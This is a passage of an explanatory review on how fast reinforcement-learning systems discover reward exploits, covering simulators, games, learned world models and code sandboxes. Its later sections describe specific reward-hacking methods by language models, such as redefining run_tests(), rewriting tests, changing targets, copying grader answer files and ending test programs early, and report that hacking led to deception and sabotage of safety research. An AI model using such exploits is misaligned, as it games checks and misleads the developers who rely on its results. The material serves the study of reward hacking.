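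Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, changes these numbers by omitting the division by the standard deviation. A lone exploit in a group of eight then gets an advantage of 0.875, and each of six rewarded trials gets 0.25. In a small simulation, Bay and Yearick trained policies on 6,000 artificial prompts for 150 steps. GRPO raised the average success rate on the initially hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. Success in this simulation could not come from exploits, but the division should help rare exploits in the same way.

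*DAPO* (2025) describes a variant that discards groups whose trials all earn the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this was the fastest method on the hardest prompts, but it needed 3.5 times as many trials. A group with a lone exploit always stays in the batch and makes up a larger share of the update. With this method, the number of training steps understates the number of trials. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that researchers who use it count only the steps in which the policy learns, while the sampling may have taken, for example, five times as many.

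The same paper calculates how many trials a prompt needs, on average, to produce at least one success and one failure. If p is the probability of success, the average is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, or about ten trials when p is 10% and about 1,000 when p is 0.1%. A system that kept sampling one prompt until it had both could therefore run 1,000 trials on a problem that the model can't solve, and its first success would be an exploit.

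### Prime Intellect's planted words

The calculations so far assume a known probability, which researchers rarely have for a real exploit. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* avoids this problem by planting an exploit whose frequency is easy to measure. It is a May 2026 blog post by a company that sells training infrastructure, not a peer-reviewed paper, and it also promotes a programme of free training runs on the company's service.

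The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write short texts. Part of the reward, which the post calls the visible reward, depended on the stated task. The hidden part depended only on whether the text contained a certain word, which the prompt never mentioned:

reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

The post doesn't give the value of w. Each run lasted 100 training steps with a batch size of 128. Using the word is a very simple exploit, since it takes no skill and the reward function accepts it every time. Anyone can count its occurrences exactly.

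In the first experiment, the model had to write a story about an ancient forest, with no other requirements. Prime Intellect trained the model separately with six hidden words and recorded when each word appeared in half of the stories, the point defined here as takeover. The third column below is calculated from the mean wait, 1/p, at 128 trials per step.

| Hidden word | Share of stories before training | Expected wait for the first occurrence | Steps to 50% |
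|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 5 steps | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2.5 steps | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 1.7 steps | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 0.5 steps | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 0.1 steps | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | Under 0.1 steps | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that an early "search" phase takes up most of the time for words that start below about 1%. The table contradicts this if search means waiting for the word's first occurrence. "Tuesday" should have appeared near step 5, and with 95% probability by step 15, but it was still in just under half the stories at step 100. Growth was probably slow because the word initially appeared only about once every five steps, so for a long time most updates contained no example of it to strengthen. The claim would be more accurate if search included the wait for enough occurrences to start growth.

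This depends on the starting frequency of "Tuesday", which may be very uncertain. All six published frequencies are multiples of 1/640, rounded to two decimals. The post doesn't give the number of stories behind them, but the company probably counted words in 640 stories, or five batches of 128. If so, the figure for "Tuesday" is based on a single story. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true frequency between about 0.004% and 0.9%. At the low end of that range, the expected wait for the word to appear would be almost 200 steps, longer than the whole run, and the search explanation could be right after all.

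"Ocean" is a better test because it has three occurrences on the same reading. Even at the low end of its range, about 0.1%, it should have first appeared around step 8. It took 44 steps to reach half of the stories, so for this word at least, waiting for the first occurrence took up a small part of the time.

The batch size is a smaller uncertainty. One page of Prime Intellect's documentation defines it as the number of trials in a training step, which is the definition used in the table, but another defines it as the number of tasks, each of which the model attempts several times. If the second definition applied to this experiment, the first occurrences would have come even sooner, which would further weaken the search explanation.

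The post also states that the relationship between frequency and time flattens below 1%. Only the similar times for "copper" and "ocean" support this. "Ocean" is about 3.3 times rarer than "midnight" and took 26 steps longer, whereas "midnight" is five times rarer than "forgotten" and took only seven steps longer. "Tuesday" is half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long. On these figures, the relationship becomes steeper for rare words, as the reasoning about GRPO suggests, though six words are too few to establish a curve.

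The words also differ in how well they suit the model's original stories. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as a copper key for example, and training on it barely changed the frequencies of the other words the company tracked. Training on "Tuesday" changed nine of those frequencies by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model seems to have switched from fairy tales to a more specific, adventurous kind of story in which a weekday could plausibly appear. This larger change may have taken extra time, however common "Tuesday" was at first.

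### Is any exploit rare enough to be safe?

Prime Intellect claims that no level of rarity is safe, because a rare exploit only takes longer to develop. The experiment supports this for exploits as rare as about one trial in 640. It can't support the claim for an exploit with a probability of one in a million per trial, which would have had a 1.3% chance of occurring at all in a run's 12,800 trials.

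Other training runs suggest that an exploit with a non-zero probability doesn't always take over. Lyu and colleagues' run without planted exploits produced a few exploitative answers but never reached onset. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning failed to elicit hacking from Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on a dataset meant for studying it. Neither result rules out a takeover in a longer run. But for a team with a fixed training budget, an exploit that needs ten times that budget to take over may not matter unless the team moves to a faster simulator.

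### The effect of task difficulty

For most of its other experiments, Prime Intellect used "silver" as the hidden word and gave the model writing tasks with strict rules. One prompt asked for a text about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, all in lower case and without commas, among other rules. A program checked each rule. The company kept the prompts and the hidden word the same and changed only how the checks counted towards the visible reward.

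| How the visible reward worked | What happened to it | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| The text had to pass every check | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counted | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| The text had to pass any one check | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

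The hidden word took over fastest when the model couldn't improve its visible reward because the task was either too hard or already mastered. Prime Intellect attributes this to the two rewards competing for a limited amount of learning per step.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation would produce this competition. Suppose the word adds 0.1 to the reward and only one text in a group of eight contains it. If the visible rewards are all equal, that text gets an advantage of 2.5 and the others get −0.35, a gap of about 2.8. If the visible rewards vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word creates a gap of only about 0.5. The value of w therefore matters a lot when the visible rewards vary, but hardly at all when they are equal.

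The experiment may not have used this division. According to Prime Intellect's documentation, its training software leaves the division out by default, and the post doesn't mention a different setting. Without the division, the word would be worth the same 0.1 in both cases, and the advantages of 2.5 and 0.5 would not apply. The rewards could still compete in other ways, for instance if the training software limits the total size of each update.

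One attempt to block the exploit made it worse. Prime Intellect added a rule to the visible task banning words that contain the letter "v", which ruled out the hidden word, "silver". The rule also banned many ordinary words, so the visible reward became harder to raise. Once that reward stopped improving, the model turned to "silver", even though using it broke the rule.

Instructions in the prompt also had surprising effects. The 1B model reached the 50% mark at step 64 with no extra instruction and at step 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colours. A 3B model reached it at steps 66 and 53 respectively. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made the models more likely to use related words, including "silver". A third instruction, which permitted the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, made the exploit appear sooner in the 1B model, at step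 51, but with the same instruction the exploit did not take over in the 3B model within 100 steps.

The post includes no repeated runs with different seeds, so it is hard to know which of these differences are real. The run with no extra instruction took 64 steps and the run that averaged all the checks took 58, although the post describes no clear difference between the two setups. If chance alone can shift the result by six steps, the gap between 47 and 51 in the table is weak evidence of a real difference, though the gap between 38 and 77 is more convincing.

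### Three phases of growth

Prime Intellect describes three phases in the runs where "silver" took over. At first, almost no texts contain the word and the hidden reward hardly varies within a group, so there is almost nothing to learn from. The share of texts containing the word then rises to about half over roughly 20 steps. In the last phase, which the company calls liftoff, the share passes 50% and stays above it, and the variation in reward disappears again because nearly every text contains the word.

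In every such run, the variation in the hidden reward peaked within two steps of liftoff, when between 34% and 58% of the texts contained "silver". Any reward that is either 0 or 1 varies most when half the texts earn it, because its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts that earn it. The peak therefore confirms that the word was spreading but does not explain why it spread when it did.

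The length of the middle phase matters more to someone supervising a run. With "silver", an engineer who read a sample of texts every 20 steps could have found almost no trace of the exploit in one sample and seen it in half the texts in the next. Prime Intellect says an experiment takes 30 minutes. If that covers 100 steps, the whole rise took about six minutes.

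## Exploits in physics engines, games and learned simulators

To run as fast as possible, a simulator models only part of the world, and only approximately. A learning system may be able to exploit any of these simplifications. It will tend to find an exploit sooner if more of its ordinary behaviour triggers the fault and if it has less to learn first.

### How simulated physics goes wrong

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates how bodies move and collide. It advances the simulated world in short jumps called time steps. The simplest way to do this, the Euler method, assumes that a body keeps its current velocity and acceleration for the whole time step, h:

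new position = old position + velocity × h

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × h

The assumption is slightly wrong whenever the acceleration changes during the step, and the errors can add energy that a real system would not gain. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring f times a second, the method multiplies the energy by 1 + (2πfh)² at every time step. If h is one millisecond, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. A weight that bounces ten times a second has about 51 times its initial energy after one second.

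Fast, jerky motion is a likely source of free energy in a simulation because it can cause numerical errors to accumulate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim, using an engine with the simple Euler method. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

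Collisions cause a different kind of error. A foot moving down at two metres per second travels two centimetres in a ten-millisecond time step, so it may already be below the floor when the engine next checks for contact. The engine then pushes it back out. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground between time steps. The correcting force made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Because a robot's design affected the simulator's accuracy, the search could find faster robots by making the physics less accurate.

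Numbers can also become too large for the memory set aside for them and roll over to zero. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it "almost immediately" found controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The controllers applied so much force that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which counted as a very gentle landing.

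The overflow was probably quick to find because any braking that was hard enough could trigger it, whereas a smooth stop needs well-timed changes in pressure. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici observed a similar imbalance in an experiment without a bug. Their small wheeled robots often reached a light by spinning towards it, although a textbook design steers there almost directly. A very large share of the possible controllers produced spinning, and only a tiny share produced the textbook movement.

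Finally, a simulator may lack a limit that its users take for granted. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model and ran the search again, but it found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

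Lehman and colleagues record no trial counts for these cases, so the most precise description of speed available is "almost immediately". They also chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often simulators have exploitable bugs. A bug can delay a behaviour as well as create one. In the collection's one comparison of speeds, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen found that a search for ways to control a simulated robot arm took five times as long after a change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The search eventually found controllers that whipped the elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot.

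### Bugs in finished games

A game can still contain exploits after years of human play. In the Atari game Q*bert, a player hops between platforms to complete a level. Researchers at the University of Freiburg trained a system that found a sequence of moves after which the game failed to advance to the next level. The platforms blinked, and the system kept collecting points. Lehman and colleagues report that the exploit raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

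What a system learned beforehand can also affect whether it finds a bug. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI project that trained agents to play Minecraft, first by imitating videos of people and then by reinforcement learning. If a player clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without being made. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent that started from the general imitation model learned this trick and never went on to make a wooden pickaxe, which requires a real crafting table.

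Another agent, which started from a model specialised in the first few minutes of human play, did not learn the trick. The researchers attribute this to the model's strong existing tendency to make basic tools properly. Both agents could have exploited the same bug, so the number of trials before discovery must depend on more than the game.

Rules that end a trial early can also hide exploits. In a common simulated task, a humanoid has to run forward, and the trial stops if its torso drops too low. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for varied ways of moving. The humanoid fell over and learned to glide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Under the usual rule, trials would have ended before this movement could earn much reward, no matter how many the simulator ran.

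### The six stages of hide-and-seek

The most detailed record of when exploits appear comes from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three agents each in a play area simulated with the physics engine MuJoCo. The area contained walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes, which the agents could grab, move and lock in place.

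Each trial lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers could not move and nobody earned reward, so the hiders had time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per time step if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The reward had no term for boxes or ramps, but the teams went through six stages, each a response to the one before.

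| Stage | New behaviour | Trials since the start | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start | – |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes | About 25 million | 6 |
| 3 | Seekers climb into forts using ramps | About 100 million | 26 |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far from their fort | About 110 million | 28 |
| 5 | Seekers "surf" on boxes to the fort | About 380 million | 98 |
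| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes first | Not reported | – |

The hours in the last column are estimates. Baker and colleagues give the wall-clock time only for stage 4, which took 34 hours and 132.3 million trials in their experiment on batch size. The estimates for the other stages assume the same rate, about 3.9 million trials an hour. The table lists 110 million trials for stage 4 rather than 132.3 million, perhaps because the two figures come from different runs or different criteria for reaching the stage. Even so, box surfing must have taken several days. People playing the same 380 million games at one minute each would have needed about 720 years.

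Box surfing was possible because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker could use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, grab the box and push itself forward, and the box moved with it. A real person could not move a box this way while standing on it, because they would have nothing to push against except the box itself.

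The seekers took 380 million trials to discover surfing, and about 270 million of those came after the hiders had begun to lock the ramps. Before then, the seekers had little use for surfing because they could carry a ramp to the fort. How long the exploit took to appear therefore depended on the hiders' behaviour as well as on the simulator. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, and a run stopped at 300 million trials would have seemed to confirm this.

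The reward did not reliably reveal these changes because, as the researchers point out, a team can discover a new skill without any change in its reward. They also tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked, but these measures showed only a slight increase in box movement when surfing began.

The agents found other exploits besides surfing. Dharna and colleagues report that in an early version without boundaries, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever. OpenAI added walls around the play area and a penalty for going too far outside it. The hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

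More variation between trials led the teams to reach more stages. With random walls, they reached all six. Without walls, they reached four at most, and with only one agent on each team they reached two. Repeating exactly the same setup can help a system find an exploit that depends on a precise position, but here a fixed setup might rarely have offered the arrangements of boxes and ramps that surfing needed to develop. Randomising a simulator therefore does not reliably slow discovery.

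### Larger batches saved time, not trials

Baker and colleagues also varied the batch size. Their standard batch contained 64,000 pieces of experience, each ten time steps long. Larger batches made training much faster in wall-clock time because the system needed fewer updates. Batch size barely affected the number of trials needed to reach stage 4, at least down to 32,000.

Within that range, a team with more computers would therefore see the same behaviour in less time, but after roughly the same number of trials. Runs with batches below that range, of 16,000 and 8,000, never converged, so nobody knows whether they needed many more trials or would never have reached stage 4. They may have failed to converge because a smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of which actions earn reward.

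The batch size comparison goes only as far as ramp locking, a legitimate strategy. Surfing may have depended on batch size differently, because it required a rarer combination of actions. During training, a second network estimated each team's expected reward. When this network received only the agent's own observations, and not information about the whole play area, training with the same computing budget never got past stage 3. Such a run would have produced no surfing, even though the simulator still had the flaw.

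The paper's appendix measures more directly how a rule changes how quickly an unintended strategy appears. In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers hoped the hiders would build large forts around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers tried three versions of a penalty for hiders that went near the walls.

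| Penalty for going near the walls | Experience before the trap appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion samples |
| Only after the preparation phase | 70 billion samples |
| Throughout the trial | 140 billion samples |

Each extension of the penalty doubled the experience needed to learn the strategy, but neither prevented it. With the strictest version, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box. The figures are round numbers given without a range, so the doubling may be a coincidence. The trap also isn't clearly an exploit, because it did protect the food. Still, the penalty delayed an unplanned strategy without fixing the rule that allowed it by leaving the seekers helpless during preparation.

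### Model size and training time

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately produced unintended behaviours, whereas the hide-and-seek researchers noticed them as they arose. They trained policies on flawed "proxy" rewards and measured the results with a separate "true" reward that expressed the intended goal. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19 in a city, blood glucose control for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

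| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall in larger models? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No |
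| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, without a sudden shift |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Small models learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Models above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway went faster, but it left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition.

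This is indirect evidence about discovery speed, because the transitions occurred between separately trained models of different sizes, not within a single run. The smaller models may have been unable to represent the exploit, or may have needed more trials to find it.

Pan and colleagues varied training time in Riverraid, using a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but with more training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The same flaw had looked harmless when they varied only model size, so short tests of several model sizes could miss an exploit that would appear in a longer run.

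In the traffic simulation, letting the policy choose its acceleration in finer steps also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the version of Riverraid that rewarded staying alive without shooting, some agents exploited an accidental bug. They found a way to halt the plane at the start of the level while the simulation carried on, which let them survive without flying.

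Later results do not show that larger models consistently find exploits sooner. In Prime Intellect's hidden-word experiment, models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters took almost the same number of training steps to use the word in half their texts. In the Minecraft experiment, the behaviour the agent had already learned to imitate seems to have made the decisive difference. Model size may determine which exploits are possible, while the starting policy has more influence on how soon they appear.

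### Simulators learned from data

Programmers write the rules of a physics engine, whereas a world model, such as the learned simulator in XSoma, is a neural network that learns the rules from recordings. Its predictions have errors wherever the recordings contain too little information, and a policy trained in the world model can exploit those errors.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, demonstrated this with a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The reward is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They built the learned version in stages:

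1. They recorded 10,000 trials in which an agent acted randomly.
2. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die.
4. A very small policy, with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, trained entirely inside these predictions.
5. They tested the policy in the original game.

In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting in some trials. When a fireball began to form, the policy could move in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why learned simulators are easy to exploit. The policy can reach situations unlike those in the recordings, where the predictions are poor. It also had access to the second network's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated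 the predictions.

The second network produced probabilities for what might come next, and a setting called temperature controlled how randomly the simulator chose among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 trials of the original game. The table gives average survival in time steps, with the spread of results after the ± sign.

| Temperature during training | Learned game | Original game |
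|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions, for comparison | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policies survived almost the full minute in the learned game but only about five and a half seconds in the original, no better than random actions. Someone who saw only the training score would have thought the task was solved. The policy that did best in the original game was trained at a temperature of 1.15, which made the learned game harder than the original. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the policy learned less.

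The result at the lowest temperature is a poor example of a policy discovering an exploit. With so little randomness, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so nearly every policy would have earned an almost perfect score from its first trial. The disappearing fireballs are a better example because the agent had to move in a particular way, but Ha and Schmidhuber do not say how many trials it took to learn this.

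Errors also build up over the length of an imagined trial. Suppose each predicted step has a 1% chance of departing from reality in a way that matters. A 15-step sequence then has an 86% chance of staying accurate, while a 500-step sequence has less than a 1% chance. *Physical AI* describes MBPO, a method that, like XSoma, limits this problem by using short imagined sequences that start from recorded states. Longer sequences let a policy learn from more distant consequences of its actions, but they also give it more opportunities to exploit the model.

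*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards with random noise that averages to zero. For a basic learning algorithm called REINFORCE, such noise does not bias the updates, and its effect shrinks as the number of imagined trials grows. A systematic error, such as a monster that reliably fails to shoot, does not average out, and extra trials make it easier for the algorithm to detect that the error earns reward.

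Current work applies the same idea to far more complex simulators. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, describes Dreamer 4, which trains a Minecraft agent inside a world model learned largely from existing recordings. World-VLA-Loop trains robot policies that take images and written instructions as input. The system's world model predicts both the next images and whether the robot has succeeded, so a policy could learn to exploit an error in either prediction.

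World-VLA-Loop adds trials from the updated policy to its world model's training data, because a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy reaches. A learned simulator can therefore become less reliable during training even though it has not changed. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls model exploitation the failure mode of training policies in a learned simulator. It describes WoVR, which updates the world model along with the policy and starts imagined sequences from selected key images to limit the build-up of errors.

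Each update to the world model may remove one exploit and introduce another, so an estimate of discovery time made at the start of training could soon be outdated.

### What survives outside the simulator

An exploit of a simulator bug usually fails on hardware, where the bug doesn't exist. The failure can be complete, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's results, although their "real" environment was itself a video game. A policy that relied on the bug for nearly all its reward may never have learned the intended skill.

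Such a failure can also be dangerous. Feldt's controllers scored well because the simulator recorded their enormous braking force as zero. On a real aircraft carrier, the same commands could have injured the pilot or destroyed the aircraft.

An exploit of the reward function can carry over from a simulator to the real world because it doesn't depend on faulty physics. Before his creatures twitched through water, Sims tried to breed creatures that could walk by rewarding their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some added a somersault to go further. Lehman and colleagues classify this behaviour, unlike the twitching, as the result of a badly specified goal. A real body of that shape would also fall over, and it would earn the reward if only its speed were measured.

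It isn't always obvious from watching a behaviour whether it depends on a simulator bug. In one study, researchers searched for ways to move a simulated six-legged robot, including a gait in which its feet never touched the ground, which they thought impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This looks like a simulator bug, but it requires only a body that can support itself that way, so it might well work on a real robot.

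During further training on the robot, a simulator exploit would stop earning reward, so training would no longer reinforce it. A reward exploit that still worked would earn reward from the first physical trial and could become more common. A sharp drop in reward after the move to hardware therefore suggests that the policy relied on the simulator, although ordinary inaccuracies in the simulator can also cause one. A reward exploit may cause no drop, so engineers need to check the robot's behaviour against the intended task even when its reward stays high.

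## Language models in code sandboxes

Language models that write code usually practise in a code sandbox, an isolated computer that contains a task and an automatic checker. After every trial, the training software restores the original files, so the next trial starts from the same state. The model can delete files or crash programs without damaging anything outside the sandbox.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used sandboxes of this kind to test how often existing models use exploits. The model reads a task description, runs commands and writes its results to an output folder. A grader outside the sandbox computes the correct results from hidden data and passes or fails the attempt. The sandbox has no network access, and an attempt can last at most 15 minutes.

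A sandbox simulates a programmer's job, but the commands and programs in it are real. Its flaws are therefore in the checker and in the files that the model can read or change, rather than in simulated physics. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 model had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands to do honestly. The model instead found a file meant for the grader that listed the answers, and copied them with two commands.

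### Trials per step and per day

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles, with 256 trials per step (16 answers to each of 16 prompts). A run of 200 steps, or 51,200 trials, took about three hours on four GPUs. That is about 410,000 trials a day, roughly a twenty-fifth of the rate for the 8,192 simulated humanoids.

Each of those trials was a single short answer. An agent that runs commands, reads the output and tries again may need minutes or hours per trial, and a sandbox can do little to speed this up. A physics engine can simulate a robot's walk much faster than real time, but a test program that needs ten minutes on a computer also needs ten minutes in a sandbox on that computer. If a task takes eight hours, one copy of the sandbox can run only three trials per day. The table shows how long 25,600 trials, or 100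 steps of 256 trials, would take if every trial used its full time and updates took no time.

| Time per trial | Trials per copy per day | 25,600 trials on 256 copies | 25,600 trials on 2,560 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96 | 25 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 8 hours | 3 | 33 days | 3.3 days |

Parallel copies therefore matter more for long tasks, but they can't shorten the time each trial takes. If an exploit takes 100 sequential updates to learn, and each update waits for its eight-hour trials, learning it takes 33 days with any number of copies. Extra copies then only make each batch larger. Larger batches can still save time, as they did in hide-and-seek, and Deng and colleagues found that more answers per prompt can bring an earlier onset.

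### Does pretraining replace trials?

Wong and colleagues' model learned an exploit in far fewer trials than the hide-and-seek agents, which took 380 million to learn box surfing. Each prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defined its own function with that name, that function replaced the real one. Nobody told the model about this replacement, but after 80 to 100 steps, or about 20,000 to 26,000 trials, exploits outnumbered correct answers. This happened in every run that Wong and colleagues observed without a countermeasure.

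One explanation is that models already encountered the exploits during pretraining, when they learned to predict huge amounts of text. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that coding models may know how test programs work and how to interfere with them, and that reinforcement learning amplifies this knowledge.

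Pretraining makes exploits easier to reach. A policy that typed random characters would have less than a one in 10^25 chance of producing "def run_tests", which begins such a function. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B attempted the exploit in 0.09% of its answers. At 256 trials per step, that is one attempt every four or five steps, with a 95% chance of at least one by about step 13. Some attempts would have failed, so the first rewarded one may have come later. Even so, pretraining probably reduced the wait for the first occurrence to a small part of the 80 to 100 steps.

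This doesn't prove that the model had seen the exploit before. It could write Python and the prompt named the function, so it may have needed no knowledge of cheating. Box surfing also requires a long sequence of well-timed movements, whereas replacing a function takes a few lines of code. To test whether knowledge of exploits speeds up discovery, researchers have to vary that knowledge and keep the task the same.

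### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and target and another with the test, and it returns edited versions of both. The reward depends on whether the returned test passes, so the model can earn it by rewriting the test or changing the target. A second check, which doesn't affect training, shows whether the expression solves the original problem.

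Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on the game by reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to exploit it, while the others improved at the game itself.

Khalifa and colleagues then added supervised fine-tuning, a common preparatory stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, as developers often do, including those that passed by cheating. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples, or roughly 190, were exploits.

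After fine-tuning, the six models that had resisted still exploited the game in almost none of their answers. Reinforcement learning then brought the behaviour back. The exploit rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. The paper states that all the models learned the exploit within 100 steps, which is 25,600 trials if the batch size of 32 counts problems with eight answers each. Its results contradict this, because Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

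When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B again, exploitation stayed near zero for the whole run. This is the best evidence that prior exposure can replace trials, since only the examples differed. They tested this with only one model, though.

They also varied the share of exploits in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. In all three models, exploitation rose more slowly with 5% than with 10% or 20%. The share of exploits may matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% exploitation after seeing about 190 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after 100 among 2,000. The smaller set also contained fewer honest solutions, which may have contributed. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), by another group, used the same game with exploits in 10% of the examples, and reinforcement learning on the flawed reward again quickly led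 to exploitation.

The examples also affected which exploit the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B had seen none, and all its exploits changed the target. In one answer, it failed three times to reach 57, suggested the problem might contain an error, and changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

### Learning about exploits from documents

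A model can also read about an exploit without seeing anyone use it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studied this with a model that first reads synthetic documents and then trains by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The documents contain facts about how the coding environment runs and tests programs, including ways to make a failing program pass. According to Hu and colleagues, who followed the paper's design, they stand in for technical material that a model might meet during earlier training.

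Later accounts of the Anthropic study focus on what happened after the hacking began and don't give the training step at which it started. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that learning to hack sharply increased other unintended behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. An exploit that spreads quickly in a sandbox can therefore have effects outside it, although these accounts don't show that faster discovery makes the effects worse.

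Hu and colleagues repeated the approach with four openly available models and 500 steps of GRPO on hard programming problems. The instructions in the prompt did not mention exploits. All four models learned to use at least one of three known methods:

- ending the test program early with a signal that it had succeeded
- returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer
- adding a settings file that changes failed tests to passes in the report.

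Llama-3.1-8B had resisted the exploit in Countdown-Code but mostly used early termination here, so its earlier resistance was not general. The documents may not be the only reason for the change, because the tasks were also harder and the exploits were different.

Documents about some exploits also don't prevent a model from learning others. The two Qwen models sometimes wrote the expected test answers directly into their code, which was not one of the three methods.

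### Exploits that models found unprompted

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming puzzles. The models could overwrite the test function but were not told to, and they received no documents or examples. Successful exploits still appeared after about 25 steps, which suggests that documents or examples are not the main cause of fast discovery.

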